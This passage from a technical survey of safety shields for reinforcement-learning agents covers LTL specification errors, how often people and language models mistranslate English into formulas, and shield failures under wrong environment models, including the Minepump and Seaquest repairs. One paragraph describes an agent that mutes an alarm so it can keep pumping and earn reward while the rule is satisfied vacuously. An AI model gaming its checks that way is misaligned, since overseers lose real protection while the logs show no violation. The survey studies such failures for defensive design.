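| G(alarm → (¬pump U reset)) | violated | violated |
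| alarm → (¬pump W reset) | satisfied | satisfied |

Trace 1 violates only the version with U, because U requires someone to press reset eventually. Trace 2 satisfies only the version without G, because that version applies only to an alarm at the first step.

The designer will probably notice the mistake with U. If the model allows an alarm that the agent cannot prevent and an operator who never responds, no controller can satisfy the formula, so no shield exists. If the designer leaves out the G, the construction still produces a shield. But if the alarm is silent at the first step, the formula is already satisfied and the shield never blocks anything.

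### Rules whose condition never occurs

Any trace without an alarm also satisfies the correct pump rule, whatever the pump does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is harmless if the plant has no faults, but it can hide a mistake. If the labelling function makes "alarm" true only above 120 degrees and the sensor's scale ends at 100, "alarm" never becomes true, so the pump can overheat while the log shows no violations.

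An agent can also satisfy the rule vacuously through its own actions. If it can mute the alarm and earns reward for pumping, it can mute the alarm and keep pumping without triggering the rule. The shield allows this because the formula restricts only the pump. Adding the rule G ¬mute would prevent it, but the designer would have to anticipate muting.

### How often people get LTL wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace *Little Tricky Logic* to a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. The team then surveyed students and researchers over two years. In the first round, 90 students answered questions and wrote new ones for each other. Later rounds used the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions.

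Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights. Any formula equivalent to the expected one counted as correct. The table below shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

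The most common mistake in writing formulas was omitting a G, either at the front or around part of the formula. At least one answer to every question had this mistake. Some participants also added operators that didn't belong. One common result was G(Red) U ¬Red. Red cannot stay on forever and later go off, so this formula is true only if Red is off at the first step.

About half of the 57 students, 9 of the 11 interviewed students, and two researchers took U to mean W at least once when reading formulas. Participants rarely made this mistake when writing formulas. A reviewer with this misconception could approve the wrong version of the pump rule.

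These rates probably overstate how often engineers make mistakes, because Greenman and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. Some wrong answers also matched another reasonable reading of the English, since "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. But the formulas were short, and long specifications offer more chances for error. Someone could also answer correctly despite a misconception, for example by adding a redundant F(y) to a formula that already contains x U y.

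### How often language models get LTL wrong

Designers can ask a language model to write the formulas instead. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested five models on this task. To build the benchmark, a program generated random formulas, discarded trivial and contradictory ones, and translated the rest into English by fixed rules. Three language models then paraphrased the sentences. The benchmark contains 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the original formula.

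The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 67.7 percent correctly from instructions alone, and 69.0 percent when the prompt also included examples. The weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 44.5 and 46.7 percent. All the models did worse on more complex formulas, even after controlling for the length of the English sentence.

Some of the benchmark's formulas nest temporal operators nine levels deep, far deeper than most safety rules need, so these error rates don't carry over directly to practice. Unclear or inaccurate English also caused some of the errors. Reviewers checked the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3 percent of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points.

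In a more practical test, Bayat and colleagues turned the formulas into instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated only 48.4 percent of these instructions into formulas. The synthesis that followed was much more reliable. When a translation was correct and the synthesis software supported it, the software found a controller 97.3 percent of the time, and every such controller satisfied its formula.

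Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested newer models on three sets of instructions. The first has 678 robot instructions about visiting places and handling objects. The second has 1,992 sentences from Bayat and colleagues' data, with formula structures absent from the small translators' training data. The third has 599 commands for a mine rover, including some for blasting. The table gives the percentage of correct translations. The two large models were each run once.

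| Translator | Robot instructions | New formula structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Multiple-choice translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

In the best result for the mine rover, about 17 of 599 formulas are wrong, which is a lot when a command may involve explosives.

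The multiple-choice translator is a small model that Schön and colleagues designed to run on a robot. It answers questions with fixed options, such as whether the instruction forbids a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from its answers. The formula is therefore always well-formed, but it can still have the wrong meaning. In one version, the options come from a catalogue of patterns, so the translator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of intended formulas that the catalogue can express.

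Before writing a formula, a translator also has to pick out the phrases that should become propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested this step separately on three new datasets. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 93 and 97 percent, but GPT-4o-mini only between 63 and 69 percent. If a model misses one of these phrases, the formula can omit a hazard that the original sentence mentioned.

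These tests all compare a translation with a reference, so they can't detect anything missing from the reference. A model that faithfully translates "never touch the wall" gets full marks even if the floor is covered in cables that no rule mentions. A larger dataset doesn't change this. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, including medical devices and cars, but it also pairs each requirement with a reference formula.

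### Rules that block the harmless way out

Designers who worry about omissions can list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. This guards against more unforeseen hazards but also forbids more actions that are harmless. In the workshop, they could paint lanes on the floor and use the rule G lane to keep the robot on them. If no lane crosses the wall or the cables, the rule protects both, even if nobody thought of the cables. But it also blocks the corridor if nobody painted a lane there, and it prevents the robot from leaving its lane to avoid a person.

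A strict rule can force the agent to do harm. Suppose the workshop has its original wall rule and a delivery deadline, and the designer also bans the robot from the corridor to protect visitors. The robot can now meet the deadline only by crossing the cables. It has to cross them even if it has a large penalty for damaging cables, and even at night when the corridor is empty. Without the deadline, the robot could stay where it was.

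If the model is correct, a strict rule cannot make a shielded agent break another rule in the same formula, so it can only harm things the formula doesn't protect. Suppose the pump in the earlier example drains a cellar. An alarm switches it off, the operator is away, and the cellar floods because the shield won't let the pump restart. If the formula had also included G ¬flooded, and the model had included rising water, the construction would have reported that no shield exists, and the designer would have discovered the conflict before the flood.

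In a milder example from the *Snake* experiments, the 1 percent limit on risk stopped the agent from eating apples whenever there was a slight danger of collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first. The agent did slightly better in training with the 50 percent limit. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) also notes that errors in a shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal.

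### What checks on formulas can find

Designers have several ways to look for these faults before they deploy a shield.

| Check | Omitted hazard | Wrong formula | Overly strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacuity check | no | if the rule has no effect in the model | no |
| realizability check | no | if the formula demands the impossible | only if no shield exists |
| example traces | no | if one of them exposes the difference | if a harmless trace breaks the rule |
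| review by domain experts | if an expert thinks of it | if they understand the formula or see its effects | yes, if they know the harmless alternative |
| automated refinement | no | not as such | no |

A vacuity check looks for rules satisfied for the wrong reason. For the pump, a model checker can test whether an alarm can occur in the model. A designer can also list the states in which the shield blocks an action. If the alarm is always silent at the start, that list is empty for the version without G. But the check won't find the sensor whose scale is too short if the model wrongly lets it trigger the alarm.

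A realizability check detects the mistake with U and the conflict between the pump rule and the flood rule. It cannot detect when a formula is too weak, because weakening a formula only makes it easier to satisfy.

Example traces let people judge a rule without relying on their understanding of the operators. If two engineers independently write formulas φ and ψ, a program can search for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. The engineers then only decide whether that sequence of events should be allowed. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking participants for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented some of their reading errors. Comparing two formulas fails if both engineers make the same mistake, just as MENTOR's comparison of formulas with sample traces fails if both contain the same mistake.

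Another option is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed rules and ask the user to confirm the translation before their software computes a controller. Their rules translate G as "always", so a missing G appears only as a missing "always". Users may easily overlook this, because "If the alarm sounds, the pump stays off" sounds like a general rule in English even without the word. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch.

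Automated refinement changes a specification when an agent has trouble learning to satisfy it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which works on tasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one". If the agent's success rate stays below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec analyzes the agent's attempts and can then shrink a region, add an intermediate stop or search for another path. In one example, it excludes part of a room because the agent could never reach the goal from there.

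Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore cannot relax an overly strict rule or restore traces that a wrong formula excludes. It also would not help with the cables, because the robot reaches its goal every time, so it never triggers a refinement.

The automatic checks cannot detect a hazard that nobody has named, because it does not change the trace. If two runs differ only in whether the cables break, and no proposition refers to the cables, the labelling function gives both runs the same trace, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both. Adding a proposition for broken cables would make the traces differ, but the trace with broken cables would still satisfy G ¬wall_contact, so someone would still have to decide that the damage matters.

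Domain experts can contribute that judgement. An electrician who watches a trial run may notice the cables at once, whereas someone who reviews only a formula about walls has nothing to remind them of the cables. Experts should examine the agent's behaviour as well as its rules, though their review catches the hazard only if one of them recognizes it.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* proposes learning from accidents instead, so that the agent does not repeat a mistake. Designers then don't have to list every hazard in advance, but the first accident still has to happen. The agent also needs a signal that the accident was a catastrophe, which the workshop robot would not get from a reward that doesn't depend on the cables.

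## Harm from wrong assumptions about the environment

A shield can enforce the right formula and still fail to prevent harm if its environment model or labels are wrong. For example, a tank can overflow or a mine can flood even though the shield works as designed.

### When the environment leaves the model

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the model's automaton enters its own error state when an observation contradicts the model. Let Q and M be the sets of states of the rule's automaton and the model's automaton, and F_Q and F_M the same sets without the error states. The safe states of the game are then

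(F_Q × M) ∪ (Q × (M ∖ F_M)).

The part before the union sign contains the pairs in which the rule is intact. The part after it contains all the pairs in which the model has failed, including those in which the agent has also broken the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the failed-model pairs into a single "paradise state", in which the agent's side has won, whatever happens next.

Every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so once the environment has contradicted the model, the shield allows every action. Unless the designer adds a separate mechanism for this case, the agent loses both the safety proof and the shield's protection against unsafe actions.

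The hot-water tank from earlier shows how this can happen. Its model limits the inflow to 2 litres per second, so the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres and keep it open for the required three seconds. If higher pressure in the pipe raises the inflow to 3 litres per second and nothing flows out, the level reaches 96 litres after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three. The reading of 96 contradicts the model, so the shield enters the paradise state two seconds before the overflow. From then on, it would let the agent either close the valve or leave it open.

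There is some warning in the tank example, but if a car's model leaves out ice, the first observation that contradicts the model may be that the car fails to stop.

### Faster dynamics, coinciding events and wrong labels

In the tank example, the real inflow is faster than the modelled inflow. The formula is still enforceable, but the shield steps in too late. With the correct inflow in the model, the shield would have let the agent open the valve only at 90 litres or below.

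A different problem arises if a designer writes separate rules for two events and assumes the events never happen at the same time. If they do, the rules may require opposite actions. Having the shield intervene earlier doesn't help if the agent cannot keep the events from happening together, so someone has to change the rules.

Wrong labels are harder to notice because the trace can still agree with the model. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 50 litres. In the model, the level may stay the same whether the valve is open or closed, so the stuck reading is consistent with the model. The shield allows both settings at 50 litres, and the agent can leave the valve open until the tank overflows. The recorded trace still satisfies the formula, as the proof guarantees, so the log shows no violation. Similarly, a shield can let a drone fly into a glass wall if the camera system labels the wall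 as open space.

Designers can allow for sensor errors of known size. If the gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres, they can let the agent open the valve only at readings of 91 or below, and close it only at readings of 6 or above. Complete sensor failures are harder to handle. Könighofer and colleagues point out that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while the worst-case assumption that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They suggest giving failures a probability, which replaces the absolute guarantee with a limit on risk.

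*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* takes another approach, for agents that observe only part of the state. Its shield tracks every state the environment could be in, given the observations and actions so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This protects against incomplete sensor readings. It protects against wrong readings only if the model includes them as possible. Otherwise, a wrong reading can remove the true state from the set, and the shield then checks actions only against states the agent isn't in.

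### The pump in the mine

Georgescu and colleagues examine coinciding events in Minepump, a classic test problem for controller synthesis. A pump removes water from a mine, but running it while methane is present could cause an explosion. The environment sets the Boolean variables "highwater" and "methane", and the agent sets "pump". The operator Y ("yesterday") refers to the previous step.

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
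|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | after high water, the pump runs at the next step |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | after methane, the pump is off at the next step |
| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | two steps of pumping in a row clear high water |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | high water and methane never coincide |

Under these assumptions the agent can always comply. When there is neither high water nor methane, the shield lets the agent choose whether to pump, so the agent can pump while electricity is cheap.

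If high water and methane coincide, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at the next step and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. The trace up to that point is already a bad prefix for the two guarantees together, although the agent has not yet broken either. The agent cannot reliably prevent the coincidence, because methane may keep the pump off while the water rises. Georgescu and colleagues describe the original shield's behaviour in this state as undefined.

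In the simulated mine, the inflow, the methane and the price of electricity changed at random. The reward consisted of penalties for switching the pump, running it and high water, so all totals are negative and those nearer zero are better. It included no penalty for running the pump when methane was present. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in an environment where assumption 2 held, and then ran in one where high water and methane could coincide.

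Their adaptive shield includes a program that checks the assumptions at every step. When it detects a violation, the system pauses the agent, repairs the specification and computes a new shield. In Minepump, the repair drops assumption 2 and weakens guarantee 1 to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

A run counted as a success if it satisfied this weaker rule and guarantee 2. The table gives averages, which for the learning agents are over 10 random seeds. The fixed controllers are programs computed directly from a specification, without learning.

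| Controller | Training reward | Training success | Deployment reward | Deployment success | Actions overridden in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent without a shield | −883 | 0.00 | −672 | 0.00 | – |
| agent with a static shield for both rules | −807 | 1.00 | −747 | 0.00 | 40% |
| agent with the adaptive shield | −807 | 1.00 | −765 | 1.00 | 19% |
| fixed controller, original specification | −850 | 1.00 | −821 | 0.00 | – |
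| fixed controller, repaired specification | −828 | 1.00 | −1,018 | 1.00 | – |

The static shield enforced both rules where it could and allowed the agent's chosen action when they conflicted. In deployment, its runs always satisfied guarantee 1 but not guarantee 2, so the agent must have run the pump when methane was present. The reward encouraged this because it penalized only the water. The agent still spent about 99 percent of its time in the winning region, so rare conflicts were enough to reduce its success from 1.00 to 0.00.

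This shield also overrode the agent about twice as often as the adaptive one, so frequent overrides are not evidence that a shield is protecting the agent. The fixed controller for the repaired specification complied as well as the adaptive shield, but at a much higher cost, because it could not learn when pumping was cheap. Two algorithms that learn to keep a safety cost low, without blocking any actions, complied in training but scored only 0.01 in deployment.

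The experiment shows that repair can work, but the conditions were favourable. The designers had written the false assumption as a separate line of the specification, and a single observation was enough to refute it. Both rules also concern the next step, which left a moment to compute a new shield before the pump had to be set. The simulation could pause for this computation, but in a real mine the water would keep rising. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repair can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

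### An assumption that no record can refute

Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a liveness goal that required the agent to always eventually clear high water. They wrote it as G F ¬highwater_flag, where the flag is set whenever the water is high. Synthesis showed that the specification with this goal was unrealizable, because the environment could keep methane present forever and the pump would then never be allowed to run.

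They therefore added the fairness assumption

G F (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

which promises methane-free intervals of at least two steps, again and again. Two steps of pumping are enough to clear the water. The failed realizability check was useful here, because it revealed that the goal depended on the gas, which the designers might otherwise have taken for granted.

But this is a liveness assumption, so the program that checks assumptions at run time can never detect a violation. Georgescu and colleagues let the program issue a warning, but not start a repair, when no such interval has occurred for many steps.

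A designer who knows how long methane usually lasts can choose a sensible delay before the warning. In the simulation, methane clears with probability 0.25 at each step, so only about one episode in 300 lasts longer than 20 steps. A longer episode would suggest that something had changed, such as a ventilation failure. The designer could also add a deadline to the assumption so that the program could check it, but the assumption would then be false more often.

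### Faster oxygen loss in *Seaquest*

Georgescu and colleagues used the submarine game *Seaquest* as an example with faster dynamics. Their specification forbids running out of oxygen and requires the submarine to repeatedly rescue divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. A full tank holds 64 units of oxygen, and the submarine uses one unit per step under water. It moves 4 units of depth per step, so even a round trip to the deepest diver takes only 46 steps.

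In the test environment, the rate of oxygen loss doubles once the supply falls to 48 units. A static shield then lets the submarine stay down too long. At a depth of 80, for example, surfacing takes 20 steps, so the shield lets the submarine stay until it has about 20 units left, but these now last only 10 steps.

The adaptive shield detected the faster oxygen loss and repaired the specification. It kept the oxygen rule but deleted the goals of rescuing the divers at depths 68 and 92. In the specification, the faster rate never switches off once triggered, so a full tank lasts only 32 steps. Round trips to the four depths take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps, so the two deepest divers can't be rescued before the oxygen runs out.

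The agents trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. In deployment, those with the static shield scored 0.00 and those with the adaptive shield scored 1.00. A shield computed in advance from the repaired specification also scored 1.00. The agents with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 59, compared with 225 in training. Georgescu and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder conditions and to the difficulty of transferring what the agents had learned. The two algorithms without shields also obeyed the oxygen rule this time, but they earned only 20 and 22 because they had learned to be extremely cautious.

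The shield cannot enforce the rescue goals, so success meant only that the oxygen never ran out. The system therefore scored 1.00 even though it abandoned the rescue of two of the four divers.

The designers had also done part of the repair in advance. Their specification already contained a variable for the faster rate, a rule that oxygen then falls by two units per step, and assumptions that the faster rate never starts. The repair therefore only required deleting one of these assumptions. No rule would have covered a loss of three units per step. Deleting the rules about oxygen loss would have made the model fit again, but then any dive could run out of oxygen.

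### Who decides which guarantee gives way

The repair procedure combines a program that learns logical rules from examples with a synthesis tool that checks realizability:

1. The learner weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed trace.
2. The synthesis tool checks whether the original guarantees are realizable under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learner then weakens the guarantees, if necessary several times, until no such strategy remains.

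Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, that its assumptions allow the observed trace, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. These results concern consistency, not how much harm the weaker guarantees permit.

In Minepump, two repairs would restore consistency equally well. One weakens guarantee 1, so the pump stays off and the water rises. The other weakens guarantee 2 to G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump), so the pump runs and risks an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they assume that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. This is sensible for most mines, but the opposite choice could be right if the pump is sealed and rising water has trapped miners. Their definition of success assumes their choice of repair, so a shield that ran the pump during a conflict would have scored zero even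 if nothing had exploded.

The procedure is designed to change as little as possible, and it drops a guarantee entirely only if every milder repair fails. But it measures the change in logical terms, and a logically small change can lead to deaths. The *Seaquest* repair prioritizes the submarine's oxygen over rescuing the divers. This hardly matters in a game, but a real rescue service would want to make that decision itself.

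Designers could rank the guarantees before deployment, much as defeasible deontic logic ranks conflicting rules. They would then have time to consult the people at risk. The system could instead ask an operator when a conflict occurs, but this works only if the operator has time to answer.

Repair also depends on the labels being correct. Suppose the methane sensor fails and reports methane permanently. At the next high water, the labels show both events together, so the repair procedure weakens guarantee 1 to allow for this. The pump then stays off while the mine floods, and the trace satisfies the repaired specification. The procedure can only weaken a specification, so an engineer has to restore the old rule after someone replaces the sensor. The system records which assumption failed and which guarantees it removed, so the engineer can see what has changed.

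### Other responses to a wrong model

Designers can also try to avoid false assumptions, or plan for what the agent should do when one fails. The options differ in what they guarantee:

| Response | What it guarantees | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| conservative model | no violation | while the environment does only what the model allows |
| probabilities estimated from samples, with margins of error | a limit on the probability of violation, at a chosen level of confidence | while the environment stays as it was during sampling |
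| model learned during training | no violation | only once the learned model covers the whole system |
| run-time check of assumptions | detection of a departure from the model | if a finite trace can refute the assumption and the labels are right |
| repair | no violation of the weakened safety rules | while the weakened assumptions hold |
| fallback action | nothing in general | depends on a separate argument that the action is safe |

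Of these, only a conservative model offers an absolute guarantee for the original formula from the first step. It can leave the designer without any shield, but in Minepump this would have been helpful. A designer who left out assumption 2 would have learned from the realizability check that the two guarantees conflict, and could have resolved the conflict long before high water and methane coincided. People could have written the repaired specification from the start. Repair helps more with assumptions that seemed too safe to question or too useful to give up.

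If a designer can accept some risk, data can replace some of the guesswork. If a drone has made a manoeuvre 100 times without crashing, the simplest estimate of the crash probability is zero, but at 95 percent confidence the data are compatible with a probability of almost 3 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute a range for each unknown probability and have the shield assume the worst values in these ranges. The shield also tracks how much probability of violation it may still permit. As more samples arrive, the ranges narrow and the shield becomes more permissive. In their experiments, these shields kept to the safety limit, while a shield that relied on single estimates could exceed it. The ranges describe the environment that produced the samples, so they offer no protection if that environment changes later.

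*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the shield while the agent is still learning. In tests of 21 configurations with 100 runs each, the first update usually changed the shield the most, so the agent effectively had to learn in a different environment afterwards. In an aircraft task, where the estimates improved most slowly, the adaptive method earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk.

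Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model of the environment. Their system builds an automaton from the agent's experience and treats situations as the same if they have led to similar results. It can thus block an action the agent has never tried if a similar one went wrong elsewhere. The shield treats actions it has no evidence about as safe, because otherwise the agent could not explore. A shield with a paradise state likewise allows whatever its model doesn't cover.

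The method reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven test environments, by about 77 percent in a car-racing task. In a grid shared with a randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and agents trained with the shield were safe in 73 percent of test episodes, compared with 80 percent for agents trained without one. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield also prevented some useful exploration. They prove safety only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do, which requires, among other things, that the agent eventually explore all available actions. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real drone could crash many times before the guarantee applied.

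The opposite policy is to distrust whatever the agent hasn't seen. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes continually comparing the model with reality and marking such a route as uncertified until there is enough data. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments, so how well this would work is still unknown.

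A fallback action is a last resort once the agent has left the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking, landing, or allowing only the safest available action. The last option relies on the model to rank the actions, which is reasonable if the model is right and the agent was unlucky, but less so if the agent left the region because the model was wrong. A fixed action such as landing doesn't depend on the model at run time, but it needs its own justification, since landing is safe in a field but dangerous on a motorway. When high water and methane coincide in Minepump, the designer has to choose between a fallback that allows a flood and one that risks an explosion.
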